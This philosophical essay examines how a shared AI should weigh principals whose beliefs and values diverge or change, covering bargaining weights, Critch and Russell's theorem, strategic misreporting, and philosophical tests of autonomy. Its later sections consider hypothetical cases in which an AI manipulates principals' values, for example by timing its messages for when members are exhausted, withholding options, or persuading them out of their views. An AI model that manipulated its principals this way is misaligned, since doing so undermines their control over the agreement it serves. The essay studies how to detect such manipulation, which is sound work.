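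A narrower remedy would be easier to defend. The person could rewrite contracts only in light of facts that were already settled when the delegates made their deal, such as the size of the universe, and not in light of events that were still open, such as the result of a later lottery. Lloyd assumes, for the sake of argument, that the person could in principle have known from the start that the second 100 was coming, which suggests this distinction. The narrower remedy would remove Dai's puzzle and still let delegates insure against chance. It would sometimes be hard to say, though, whether a drought or an election result was already settled when the delegates signed.

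### Whether delegates would pay for moral inquiry

If seats follow credences, each delegation can gain or lose seats depending on what the person learns about ethics. Plant describes a philanthropist who is 40% confident in a view that puts AI safety first and 60% confident in one that puts poverty first. She suspects that studying moral philosophy would bring her to 50% in each. The AI-safety delegates would gain from the study and the poverty delegates would lose (Plant's text reverses these). Plant does not know whether the delegates who stood to lose would block the study, or whether those who stood to gain would use their own share of her time for it. He leaves open whether internal bargaining can explain why moral information is valuable.

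The example is slightly odd because if she expects study to bring her to 50%, she should already have moved most of the way there. Her present credence ought to equal the average of the credences she expects to end up with. But the worry does not depend on this oddity. Suppose body A has credences of 0.8 in the health-first view and 0.2 in the wildlife-first view, and divides 100 units of its own money accordingly. It can commission a free study that points to the correct view 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, A's credence in the health-first view should rise to 0.94 if the study points to health and fall to 0.5 if it points to wildlife.

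| | Money for health | Money for wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Without the study | 80 | 20 |
| After a study that points to health | 94 | 6 |
| After a study that points to wildlife | 50 | 50 |
| Average that delegates expect if they share A's credences | 80 | 20 |
| Average that delegates expect if each is certain of its own view | 85 | 41 |

If the delegates share A's uncertainty, neither side expects to gain from the study, so neither would give up any of its budget to pay for it. If extra money for a cause is worth less the more the cause already has, both would oppose even a free study, because it puts their budgets at risk for no expected gain.

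If each delegate is instead certain that its own view is true, as Lloyd proposes, the health delegates expect the study to point to health 80% of the time, and the wildlife delegates expect it to point to wildlife 80% of the time. Both therefore want it to go ahead. Their expectations add up to 126 units, so they cannot both be right, but their certainty does not harm A. By A's own credences, the money it can expect to send to the correct view rises from 68 units to 76, so A also has good reason to want the study.

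Lloyd's own case uses an infallible oracle and three goods, X, Y and Z. Each unit is worth 10, 9 and −10 respectively under T₁ and −10, 9 and 10 under T₂, and the person has 50% credence in each theory. Without the oracle, the delegates compromise by spending 100 units on Y, which is worth 900 under each theory. With it, each side expects the oracle to back its theory, which would give it 1,000, so each would sacrifice up to 100 in value to consult it. A person who maximised expected choiceworthiness would sacrifice the same amount. If the delegates instead gave the oracle a 50% chance of backing them, they would expect 0 from consulting it, since the value would be either 1,000 or −1,000, and would refuse even if it were free.

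Lloyd points out that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not discuss the value of moral information, and that their bargainers implicitly share the decision-maker's beliefs about each action's consequences. Such bargainers would tend to obstruct moral inquiry. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model also has no counterpart to Lloyd's treatment of credences that change over time. Plant instead suggests adding undecided delegates who would benefit from making up their minds. This fits how people talk about being unsure, but someone would have to decide how many seats these delegates get and how they spend money while undecided.

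Even delegates who are certain of their views would not favour every kind of inquiry. Delegates for the wildlife-first view would oppose a study they thought was biased towards health if A would treat it as impartial. Delegates would also argue over which questions to study, since each would prefer those on which it expects to win converts. Plant reports a related suggestion from the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek that delegates would seek out non-moral facts likely to persuade the others to support what they already want. A person who wanted to learn about ethics would do better to choose her reading without consulting the delegates.

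### Beliefs that predict well

The weights in a negotiated target can also move because principals disagree about facts. Critch and Russell's theorem tells the agent how far to move them. Suppose two principals start with weights w₁ and w₂. Let P₁ be the probability that the first principal's original beliefs gave to everything the agent has since observed, given the actions it took, and let P₂ be the same for the second. For each possible action a, let E₁(a) and E₂(a) be the utility that each principal would expect, by its own beliefs, in the light of those observations. The agent's policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, at every step and for some choice of starting weights, the agent picks an action that maximises

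w₁ × P₁ × E₁(a) + w₂ × P₂ × E₂(a)

The proof starts before the agent has observed anything. At that point, each policy gives a pair of expected utilities, one for each principal, and the agent can also randomise between policies. The attainable pairs therefore form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the two expected utilities.

Critch and Russell imagine a hidden coin. With probability w₁, the first principal's beliefs and utility function are the correct ones, and otherwise the second principal's are. An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed and wants the best result on average will maximise the same weighted sum. As it makes observations, it updates its view of the coin by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent observed. When the principals share the same beliefs, these probabilities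 are always equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide it. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

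Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the robot sees a red cake. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's moves from 1:1 to 9:1.

| With a red cake, the robot could | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total at weights 1:1 | Total at weights 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Alice | 30 | 0 | 30 | 270 |
| Split it | 20 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
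| Give it all to Bob | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At 1:1 the robot would split the cake, and at 9:1 it gives Alice the whole cake. Fixed weights cannot produce the better policy. If they are more lopsided than 2:1, the same person gets every cake whatever its colour, and if they are more even than that, the robot always splits it. A small disagreement would not change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the ratio would move to 3:2 and the robot would still split the cake. That is the right choice because the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

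But the effect builds up over repeated observations. Suppose Alice gives 60% to each of ten independent events, Bob gives each 40%, and all ten occur. The ratio will be about 58:1, and from then on the robot will serve Alice almost exclusively. If principals adopt the rule for an AI that will run for decades, whoever makes slightly better forecasts may end up with nearly all the weight.

### A settled bet about facts

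The weights shifted in Alice's favour because she won a bet that she and Bob had both found attractive, not because the robot decided that her wishes matter more. Bob gave up his share of red cakes in exchange for all the green ones. He would not have agreed if the robot had been free to change the weights for other reasons.

The theorem therefore does not justify reweighting after a change of values. Each principal's utility function is fixed, and only observations change the weights. If A's credence in the health-first view falls from 0.8 to 0.6, neither A's old values nor A's new ones imply a probability for anything the AI has observed, so there is no probability to multiply A's weight by. The theorem also does not specify what the AI should do with A's new utility function, because it defines Pareto-optimality using the utility functions the principals had when they created the agent.

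People can easily mistake the result of a bet for a moral discovery. Critch observes that if a person implicitly behaved like such an agent, mixing several outlooks that each combined beliefs with values, she might feel that she had answered a moral question when she shifted towards one outlook. She would have learned only that the beliefs in that outlook predicted well. Critch's proof links facts and values by having one coin decide both, and he describes this link as a fiction.

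A problem arises when a change of values is itself something the AI observes. Suppose A had thought there was a 10% chance that it would report a lower credence this year, and C had thought there was a 70% chance. If A makes that report, the theorem multiplies A's weight of 0.5 by 0.1 and C's weight of 0.2 by 0.7, so the ratio of A's weight to C's moves from 5:2 to 5:14. C gains because it gave the report a higher probability, whatever anyone thinks of A's new values. But A decides what it reports, so it could keep quiet to protect its weight. Principals would be wise to exclude one another's reports from the observations that can change the weights.

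### What the principals must know about one another

The theorem assumes that the principals have common knowledge of the agent's policy and of one another's prior beliefs, meaning that each knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Critch and Russell call the assumption about priors critical. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure the cake is green, he may have spoken to the baker, in which case she should change her own forecast before she bets. The theorem applies only if they still disagree after each has taken the other's opinion into account. Critch and Russell fall back on a "persistent disagreement" that the agent cannot mediate, and they leave to future work how principals should reach that point.

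Critch also warns that principals might misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the AI's decisions affect them, or overstate how well they could do without an agreement. He notes that Pareto-optimality alone is a weak requirement, since a policy that serves one principal and ignores the other satisfies it. The theorem specifies how the weights should change from their starting values, but principals must settle those starting values by bargaining.

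Lloyd's remedy and the theorem conflict over what to do once the facts are known. If the robot asked what Alice and Bob would have agreed to had they known the cake was red, it would conclude that Bob would not have bet, and would split the cake. If it always reasoned like this, each of them would get 20 instead of an expected 27. Lloyd's delegates cannot make such bets because they all form their beliefs from the same person's evidence. They trade because their theories give more weight to different outcomes. When principals disagree about the facts, the gain comes from keeping the bet, and Critch and Russell note that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

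A, B and C should therefore record at signing which observations they are betting on and the probability each body gives to them. Suppose they agree to count a survey of disease near restored wetlands. A gives a 60% chance to a clear benefit, and B and C each give it 30%. If the survey finds a clear benefit, their weights move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. Later changes in A's credence in the health-first view would not alter that calculation.

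## Whether a bargain's terms should follow a principal's new values

Separate principals, unlike the delegates in one person's moral parliament, can hold one another to what they signed. Suppose that A, B and C all accept that A's credence in the health-first view has really fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 and will stay there. They could have adopted any of three rules for such a change. Under fixed terms, the AI keeps spending 57 on health and 43 on wildlife. Under automatic tracking, it recalculates the split with the new credence and spends 47 on health and 53 on wildlife. Under renegotiation by consent, it keeps the old split until all three bodies accept a new one.

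### Who gains when A changes its mind

The bodies' utility functions show what each split is worth to them.

| Health–wildlife split | A, by its new values | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57–43, the old terms | 50.9 | 49.5 | 44.2 |
| 47–53, after tracking | 49.3 | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| 60–40, A's new ideal | 51.0 | 49.0 | 41.7 |

Tracking lowers A's utility by about 3% and raises C's by 18%. If A's credence had risen to 1.0 instead, tracking would have moved health's money to 67, and A would have gained 18% by its new values. Tracking leaves a body worse off if its ideal moves towards the others' and better off if it moves away, as long as that ideal stays on the same side of the old split.

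Renegotiation changes nothing at first, because A would like health's money to rise to 60 and the other two would like it to fall, so no other split of the 100 suits everyone. But C would gain a lot from a 47–53 split and can pay for it by adding 4 units of its own money, split in the same proportions. The utilities then become 51.3 for A, 51.9 for B and 54.5 for C. Each body does better than under the old terms, and C does better than if it had spent the 4 units on wildlife by itself.

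Fixed terms are hardest to defend after a large change in a principal's values. If A's credence fell to 0.4, its ideal amount for health would be 40, while B's would still be 50 and C's 10. All three would then prefer any amount between 43 and 57 to 57, yet under strictly fixed terms the AI would refuse even a unanimous request to change it. Tracking A's new values would lower the amount too far, to 37, which is worse for B than the old terms. If any change needed everyone's consent, the bodies would settle somewhere from 43 to 50.

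### Reliance and insurance

C may have hired staff and leased wetlands because it expected 43 units a year for wildlife. If A's credence then rose to 1.0, tracking would cut that to 33, and C's utility would fall by a fifth even though C had done nothing to cause the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists expectation views among the four main types of theory of promising. On these views, a promise binds because of the expectations it creates, such as C's expectation of 43 units.

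Fixed terms also protect each body against changes in the others, but in this example the protection adds little. If A is equally likely to move to 1.0 or to 0.6, C's expected utility is 43.9 under tracking and 44.2 under fixed terms. The reliance argument is stronger because C cannot easily undo a lease, and an average over possible futures leaves out that difficulty. But long notice of any change would address much of the problem, so reliance supports changing terms slowly more than it supports making them permanent.

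### The standing of the present self

One argument for letting a bargain's terms follow a principal's new values is that fixed terms can bind people to values they have since revised. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project had created AI and aligned it to their own values, and that people had used it ever since as widely as they now use language models. Freedman argues that this AI would have held back later moral change. Bagchi (2025), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that because people continuously revise their values, voluntary obligations give force to older values at the expense of updated ones. Bagchi regards this fickleness as a valuable feature of persons, although it conflicts with other moral interests.

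The best-known case on the other side comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind, and to regard the man who asks for it as a corrupted later self. Years later he asks for her consent. She believes that the man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), a blog post that retells the story, asks whether a promise attaches to a person or to a self.

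If the obligation attaches to a self, B and C owe the 57 units to the A that signed, and today's A cannot waive them. But the young man asked to be treated this way, whereas A, B and C wrote no such instruction into their agreement. The story is also persuasive partly because his ideals are generous. If a young landlord made his wife promise never to let him forgive his tenants' debts, and he later became kinder, few readers would want her to stop him. If so, their verdict on the original case depends more on which values they think are better than on which he held first.

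Parfit (1973) argues that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that past commitments bind less when the connections are weak. If A had changed enough, it would then be less bound by the agreement it signed. Combined with the wife's reasoning, this would let a changed principal escape its duties while preventing it from giving up its rights, which B and C could hardly accept.

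Some Kantian critics answer that people have good practical reasons to set Parfit's theory of identity aside when they deliberate, even if it is true. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these replies fail. Whichever side is right, the dispute is about individuals. Organisations and states sign agreements as legal persons so that the obligations will outlast their current members or governments. A's new members therefore inherit the agreement along with A's assets.

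An argument by the philosopher L. A. Paul casts doubt on what A could have known when it signed. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger 2026) explains it with the example of having a child. People can learn what parenthood is like only by becoming parents, so they cannot work out its expected value beforehand. Parenthood may also change what they value, and standard decision theory does not settle how much weight to give future preferences relative to present ones. A body that agrees to decades under a powerful shared AI may be in a similar position.

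One reply to Paul's argument is that people can ask those who have already had the experience. Villiger doubts that this works, with or without an AI to collect the testimony. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so one person's number means nothing to another unless they can match at least two points on their scales, and according to Villiger no such points seem to exist. A better reply is that the argument is too weak to support tracking. A's ignorance at signing is a reason to allow later review, but B and C were just as ignorant, and it doesn't follow that A's new values should take effect automatically. Many changes are also much less drastic than parenthood. Members who lower a weight from 0.8 to 0.6 after a year of argument can still remember why they chose 0.8.

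Later approval also does not prove that a change was good. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a worry raised by Paul and Cass Sunstein in a paper on nudges, which are small pushes towards a particular choice. A nudge may lead someone into an experience that changes her values, and she may then approve of the nudge only because of that change.

Pettigrew's own theory, in Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, treats a person's major decisions as made on behalf of a group of her past, present and future selves, whose values she must aggregate. Future selves deserve weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may deserve some because their sacrifices put her where she is now. If A's weight is divided equally between the A that signed and today's A, its credence counts as 0.7 and the AI spends 52 on health and 48 on wildlife, though today's A would still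 prefer the old 57.

A, B and C would have to agree on how much weight the past deserves, and A would have an obvious interest in the answer. The argument from sacrifice is also stronger between principals than within one. Past A gave things up for its own future, but if C gave up wildlife money in the early years in return for more later, it did so for another party that can still repay it.

### Fairness over time

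An AI could try to treat everyone fairly over the whole period instead of choosing one moment's values. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) point out that a system that makes many decisions can serve different people at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. They score a sequence of decisions using a measure of how good it has been so far for each stakeholder, a filter that picks when to apply the measure, and a function that combines the results.

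Their example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten meals, the scorer counts how many times each friend has eaten at their preferred type of restaurant so far. The final score multiplies all these counts, as if each friend at each count were a separate person. An assistant that neglects one friend for the first ten meals therefore gets a low score even if it makes up for this later.

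The friends' tastes stay the same, but the method can be extended to principals whose values change. Suppose the agreement between A, B and C lasts ten years, and A's credence is 0.8 in the first five and 0.6 in the last five. Each principal is represented by one version for each year, the versions count equally, and the bargaining weights remain exponents. If each version cares only about its own year's spending, maximizing the product splits into ten separate yearly problems. The AI then spends 57 on health in each of the first five years and 47 in each of the rest, as it would under tracking. If every version cares equally about all ten years, A's credence counts as 0.7 throughout and health gets 52 every year. Parfit's young Russian cares about what happens to the land after his ideals have faded. The formula can't be used to choose between tracking and a compromise until the principals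 decide whether a past self's wishes about later years still count.

The order of the calculation matters too. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), whose framework Klassen and colleagues adapt, allows combining the stakeholders' results at each moment and then combining the moments. Klassen and colleagues mention the opposite order as another possibility. Suppose the AI can give A 5 and C 1 this year and swap them next year, or give each 2 in both years. If the scorer totals each body's two years and takes the lower total, taking turns scores 6 and the even split scores 4. If the scorer takes the lower result in each year and adds the two, taking turns scores 2 and the even split scores 4. Totalling A's years is also questionable once A's values have changed, because it adds satisfaction by the old values to satisfaction by the new ones.

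Later work discusses the problem but does not solve it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites Klassen and colleagues for the point that a set of answers may be pluralistic at one time and not at another. It raises a parallel question about evaluators, whose scoring rules may suit one population and not the next, but does not answer it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, model an AI that receives a sequence of requests and a sequence of stated preferences from each stakeholder. They report the usual standard of proportionality, that a group with x% of the weighted stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions, but propose no procedure for meeting it.

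Freedman has built a prototype for tracking the values of a whole population. It describes each person by a short list of weights on a few shared reward functions, and a jury of these personal models votes on the AI's possible answers. The operators periodically ask new people a small set of questions and add them to the jury pool. In one version, they also drop anyone recruited more than a set number of periods ago. If the population's values move by at most δ per period and the jury covers ω periods, using older jurors adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the error. By the same arithmetic, if A's credence fell by 0.02 a year and the AI used the average of the last five yearly polls, that average would be 0.04 too high, and health would get 2 units too much. A longer window reduces sampling noise but increases the lag.

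Freedman tested the prototype on simulated people, with weights set by hand to resemble the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed centuries, the rules agreed in one of three. Giving past selves seats may therefore make the choice of voting rule matter more, although the evidence is weak because the test used three questions and simulated voters. The test also doesn't address the hardest part of A's case, because Freedman's jurors have not bargained with one another and none of them is owed anything.

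### When a false report pays

Tracking gives A an incentive to hide or misreport its credence. After its credence falls to 0.6, A can keep health's money at 57 by saying nothing, or raise it to exactly 60 by claiming that its credence has risen to 0.86. Bachmann and colleagues discuss the principle that stakeholders should never do worse by stating their preferences than by staying out. Tracking violates a similar principle, because A does worse by reporting its new credence than by keeping quiet.

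A also has reason to lie when its values haven't changed. If its credence is still 0.8 and it claims 1.0, health gets 67 instead of 57, and A's utility rises from 53.9 to 58.2 because 67 is closer to its ideal of 80. B and C can misreport too. If all three choose their best reports in response to one another, A claims 1.0, B and C both claim 0, and the AI spends 50 on each purpose. This happens whether A's true credence is 0.8 or 0.6, so a rule meant to follow A's values no longer responds to this change in them.

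Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, study the same weakness in city budgets that residents divide by averaging their proposals. They report an experiment in which people under an averaging rule mostly pushed their proposals towards the extremes. For budgets split between two purposes, they analyse a remedy called the Uniform Phantom mechanism, which takes a median instead of an average. In the running example, the weights can stand for ten votes on how much health should get, with five at 80, three at 50 and two at 10. The mechanism adds eleven made-up "phantom" votes at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and takes the middle of the 21 values, which is 50.

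A cannot raise this figure by claiming 100, or gain by hiding a fall in its credence to 0.6, because the result is 50 in every case. If its credence fell to 0.4, the result would be 40, its new ideal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the general principle that lying never benefits a participant if and only if the rule in effect gives each participant its favourite item from a menu that depends only on the others' reports. Here A's menu for health runs from 30 to 50.

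Under this mechanism, health gets 50 units instead of the 57 the bodies bargained for, so A would want a larger weight before it signed. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the mechanism's result can be as much as 25 units in 100 away from the average, and that no truthful rule has a better worst case. The guarantee also weakens if the AI has a third purpose, such as B's endangered languages. *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation* (2023) describes median rules for any number of purposes, but they are truthful for voters who judge a split only by its total distance from their ideal, and the three bodies' utility functions don't have that form.

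Alternatively, the AI could draw one body at random, with probabilities equal to the bargaining weights, and follow its ideal. Nobody could gain by lying, and health would get 57 on average. But the AI would spend 80, 50 or 10 on health depending on the draw, and with A's credence at 0.8, the three bodies' expected utilities would fall from 53.9, 49.5 and 44.2 under the original bargain to 48.4, 41.0 and 40.9. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match such a lottery's expected results if utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. The bodies' utilities are not linear in money, so a certain 57 would be better for them than the lottery, but fixing the split at the average of their reported ideals would again give them a reason to exaggerate.

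*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar conflict in the standard method of training language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. With k people giving feedback, any method under which no one gains by lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. The proof uses a classic voting theorem that any such method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. The result depends on allowing any pattern of preferences, so it does not apply to a two-way budget, where each body has one ideal split and likes others less the further they are from it.

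Renegotiation by consent removes the penalty for admitting a change, since A can refuse any new split that would hurt it. But A still has a reason to mislead C about how much compensation it needs. An honest A needs just over 3 units from C to accept 47–53. If A pretended its credence was still 0.8, it could ask for about 12, and C would do better to agree than to refuse. Fixed terms remove the reason to lie after signing, but they make exaggeration at signing more valuable because its effect lasts for the life of the agreement.

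Whichever rule they choose, the bodies can discourage lying by comparing A's reports with how it spends money that is entirely its own. A body that falsely claimed a credence of 1.0 would then have to stop its own wildlife spending to make the lie believable.

### Changed circumstances and changed minds

Treaty law rarely lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have changed. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Hungary invoked changed circumstances to leave a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. It cited political upheaval, poor economic prospects and new environmental knowledge and law, but in 1997 the International Court of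 Justice held that these changes did not meet the test. A state has an even weaker case if the only change is that it now cares more about rivers.

Contract law similarly distinguishes changed circumstances from changed preferences. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owners of a music hall from their contract because the hall had burned down before the hirers could hold their concerts. If the hirers had merely lost interest in music, they would still have owed the rent. For the three bodies, this suggests that a collapse in the wildlife programme might release A, but a fall in A's credence would not.

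But the legal comparison supports fixed terms less than it first appears to. A party that changes its mind can usually break a contract and pay for the other side's loss, since common-law courts normally award money instead of ordering performance. An AI that carries out fixed terms automatically gives A no such option unless the agreement sets a price for changing them. A price would also discourage changes that benefit A only slightly. Moving the AI to A's new ideal of 60–40 would gain A 0.2%, but A would have to make up C's loss of about 6%, so it would leave the terms alone.

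## Testing whether a change of values is the principal's own

A notice period or a price for changing terms works the same way regardless of how a principal's values changed. But B and C would have good reason to object if the shared AI had talked A's members out of their old view, and A's members might object too if they found out. Philosophers discuss such cases as questions of personal autonomy, the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most accounts require both competency, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that a person's desires and values are in some sense her own. A well-informed board can meet the competency conditions and still hold a view that an AI planted in it.

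A workable test can't require a value to have no outside cause. Social and cultural factors influence everyone deeply, so nobody would be autonomous if people had to create their values from nothing, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out. Incompatibilists come close to accepting that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), they hold that people do not govern themselves if events beyond their control fully determine their motives, and that mind control only draws attention to this general problem. If they are right, A may have been no more autonomous at 0.8 than it is at 0.6, which doesn't help B and C choose between the figures.

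Their opponents, the compatibilists, are more useful to an assessor. Sripada explains in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that many compatibilists think a brainwashed person seems unfree because manipulation has damaged her psychological capacities. This can help an assessor distinguish between cases, since such damage can be present in some and not others.

### Wanting to have the desire

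Harry Frankfurt's 1971 test depends only on the person's present state of mind. Sider's lecture handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, a person's will as the desire that moves her to act, and a second-order volition as a desire for a particular desire to be her will. On Frankfurt's account, she has free will when she brings her will into line with her second-order volitions. Writers on autonomy have since used the same idea to decide which desires are a person's own.

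The test covers the unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing the craving did not move him. It would also cover a member of A who votes for health whenever the AI sends her alarming news about epidemics, but wishes that fear did not decide her votes.

The test fails when the manipulation also reaches the principal's second-order desires. If the AI has also taught her to admire fearful voters, she endorses her fear and passes. Checking whether that endorsement is really hers would require a third-order desire, then a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* record. Satisfaction here means only that she feels no restlessness or resistance, so it requires no further desire. But a principal whom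 an AI has thoroughly persuaded may feel no restlessness.

Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He thought that a person whose character comes from a manipulator can still be responsible for what she does with it, since nobody chooses all the causes of their character. That is a reasonable position on responsibility, but B and C worry that an AI could change the agreement it is supposed to carry out by influencing the people who signed it.

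### Whether the influence left judgement intact

Gerald Dworkin added a requirement of procedural independence, which says that a person's reflection on her desires must be free of influences that subvert her critical faculties, such as hypnosis, subliminal messages and coercive persuasion. Influences that improve those faculties are welcome. The member whom the AI has trained to admire fear fails this test if the training made her less able to question it. Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his revised view requires that they be able to ask whether they do.

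The requirement concerns how people reach a view, not what the view is. A's members could decide, after careful thought, to follow the AI's moral advice, and Dworkin could count that decision as their own. Some critics also require substantive independence, so that people under another's command are not autonomous even if they freely chose that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry objects that this reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. With a shared AI, however, the critics have a practical point. If A defers to the AI, later shifts in A's credences come from the AI, although B and C bargained with A.

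A harder problem for Dworkin is that examples of subversion do not provide a test for identifying it. The same praise from a tutor can give a student the confidence to challenge a textbook or stop her from checking her own work. His best reply is to judge an influence by its effect. An assessor could give A's members a flawed argument for their new view and see whether they find the flaw as readily as they find one in an argument against it.

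### Learning where the value came from

John Christman's test for whether a desire is autonomous depends on how the person came to have it. In the original version, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

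This version is too demanding for values with unhappy beginnings. A woman who fought against piano lessons as a child and now loves playing would fail it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead whether she would feel deeply alienated from the trait if she reflected on it and how it came about. Alienation means feeling constricted by the trait, as if by an external force, and wanting to reject it. Someone can therefore think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave her. A member of A who moves to 0.6 with some regret can also pass, because Christman does not require wholehearted endorsement.

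His example is a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activity only because kidnappers once tortured her, though she has forgotten the torture. If she would disavow her devotion on learning its cause, it is not autonomous, however sincere she is now. His test has a clear advantage over Frankfurt's, which she passes as long as she does not remember.

To prevent a regress, Christman also rules out reflection under conditions that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation or schooling that leaves little room for questions. But suppose the woman learns about the kidnapping and says she is grateful because it opened her eyes. Christman can discount her answer if her captors damaged her ability to reflect, but she seems to pass his test if they left that ability intact and replaced the convictions she reflects with. He could reply that replacing all her convictions also guarantees the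 result. That works for total replacement, but ordinary persuasion also changes some of the convictions by which people judge, and there is no obvious point at which such changes begin to guarantee the result. Christman says the condition needs refining, since everyone's self-reflection is distorted in systematic ways.

Reflection can also make people reject a value that really is theirs. Christman's example is Thomas Hardy's Jude, who loves his cousin Sue but, after reflecting on his marriage and his religion, persuades himself that he feels only a friend's concern for her. Similarly, some of A's members might disown a sound conviction because they are embarrassed to have got it from a machine. Despite such doubts, Christman concludes that political institutions must treat citizens as the fundamental representatives of their own values. An assessor could likewise accept what A's members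 say about their values unless the history gives a specific reason not to.

### Values that bypass a person's judgement

Alfred Mele's test, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is better suited to victims of manipulation who sincerely endorse their new values. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to instill Ann's values in Beth, who wakes up as dedicated as Ann. Their states of mind now match, so any test based only on the present must give the same result for both.

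Mele says that Beth's new values are not autonomous because they bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, she cannot practically shed them, and she did not arrange the bypass herself. Her delight with them makes no difference. If an AI changed A's credence by timing its messages for when members were exhausted, the change could fail Mele's test even if they all approved of it afterwards.

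An obvious counterexample is childhood, when people acquire values before they can assess them. Mele can answer that a small child has no developed capacities to bypass. A harder case is an AI that works entirely through a person's judgement by giving them carefully chosen information. To handle this, Mele also requires that an autonomous agent's beliefs be conducive to informed deliberation about the matters that concern her. This requirement is sensible, but it means an assessor must look at what the AI left out as well as how it presented the rest.

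### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously lower their opinion of what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster proposes that a person's preferences are autonomous only if changing which options are available never reverses her ranking of any two options.

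Suppose the AI stops offering C any workable wildlife projects, and C's credence in the health-first view gradually rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The AI would then raise health's funding from 57 to 63, and every member of C might defend the change. Elster's test is to offer the projects again. If C's credence returns to 0.1, C had only adapted to the lack of wildlife projects.

A healthy adjustment can fail the test. A painter who loses her sight may come to care more about music than painting, and might go back to painting if she recovered, yet her love of music does not seem false. Elster would distinguish adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from character planning, in which she deliberately cultivates tastes that suit her situation. This distinction helps if the painter chose to study music, but it gives the wrong answer if her tastes simply drifted. A failed test should therefore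 prompt an inquiry into why C's options shrank, and above all whether the AI shrank them.

### Causing change and blocking it

These tests were written to catch illegitimate changes of values, but an AI can also do wrong by preventing legitimate ones. The researcher Nora Ammann argues this in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays, and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She starts from the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. She concludes that developers must ensure that AI neither causes illegitimate changes nor prevents legitimate ones.

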